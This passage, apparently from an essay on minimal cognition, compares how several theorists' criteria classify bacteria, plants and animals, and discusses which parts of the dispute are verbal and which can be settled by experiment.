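| Godfrey-Smith: sensing and responding that sustain life | proto-cognitive | at least proto-cognitive | at least proto-cognitive | cognitive | proto-cognitive |
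| van Duijn and colleagues: sensorimotor coordination | yes | yes | yes | yes, though not for planning as such | unclear |
| Barandiaran and Moreno: self-maintaining nervous activity | no | probably | yes | yes | no |
| Lyon: sensing, valuing and acting to meet needs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chis-Ciure and Levin: efficient search | yes, in some degree | yes, in some degree | yes, in some degree | yes, in some degree | yes, in some degree |
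| Fulda: open-ended response to reasons | agency only | probably agency only | unclear | yes | no |
| Adams and Garrison: content that explains behaviour | no | probably not | depends on its concepts | yes | no |
| Sims: preparation for what has not yet come | unclear | probably | yes | yes | yes, in some cases |

The woman passes every test, so she can't help us choose between them. The bacterium divides the criteria most sharply.

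Whether a bacterium passes Sims's test depends on the behaviour in question. If it tumbles less as the sugar rises, the result is unclear, because it may be preparing for the richer water ahead or only reacting to the change. It passes if it cuts back its respiration before the oxygen is gone, but van Duijn and colleagues would presumably class that as a change in metabolism, like the switch to lactose, and so not as cognition. The two accounts therefore draw the boundary in different places, and neither is simply broader than the other.

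### Whether the quarrel is about a word

Lyon and Godfrey-Smith would agree about a swimming bacterium's receptors, its memory of the last few seconds and what the swimming is good for, but Lyon would call the bacterium cognitive and Godfrey-Smith would call it proto-cognitive. No experiment could show that either of them was wrong, and to that extent their disagreement is verbal.

Lyon would say that the word still matters because it affects what people look for. In 2015 she noted that the enzyme CaMKII is critical to human memory, and that as far as she knew nobody was looking for a bacterial counterpart. That could be a loss to biology, but biologists can look for a counterpart without first deciding whether bacteria think.

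The charge also holds for the part of Adams's argument about what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition", and for Sims's reply, which surveys what they study. It partly applies to disputes over plants as well. *Individuality, subjectivity, and minimal cognition* (Godfrey-Smith 2016) cites a protest by 35 plant biologists in 2007 against the idea of "plant neurobiology". Whether plants have a neurobiology depends partly on how they signal and partly on how broadly one uses the word.

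Other parts of the dispute are about facts. Moreno's claim that bacterial swimming is just metabolism can be tested, and bacteria's attraction to sugar-like molecules they cannot use counts against it. Sims's distinction can be tested by presenting A and withholding B. An organism that prepares for B will still respond, at least for a while, and one that only reacts to B will do nothing. This test won't exclude the cockroach, but we can learn something from it about how an organism works that we could not learn by watching it in its normal surroundings.

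A rat can also learn a new link between A and B in an afternoon, whereas a bacterium whose ancestors acquired one over many generations may be stuck with it when conditions change. If single cells could also learn arbitrary associations within their own lifetimes, Fulda and Adams would find it harder to exclude them from cognition. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that the evidence for such learning in *E. coli*, the single-celled *Paramecium* and a slime mould was limited and that some of it had not replicated. For now this favours the stricter views, although a few good experiments could change that.

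Requiring content to explain behaviour also distinguishes between animals that behave differently, such as a rat that presses a lever out of habit and one that presses it for the pellets. One can accept that this difference is important and still deny, as Lyon would, that cognition begins there.

Chis-Ciure and Levin predict differences of degree with no sudden change at any point, so their measure cannot support a boundary. Others can check these differences once they agree on which blind search to use.

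Fulda's position is partly a choice of words, since Lyon could call Fulda's bacterial agents cognitive without changing anything else in his account. But Fulda's claim that bacteria lack open-ended responsiveness is empirical, and it would be false if a bacterium could adjust to problems quite unlike those its ancestors faced, as a rat does when it learns to work a lever.
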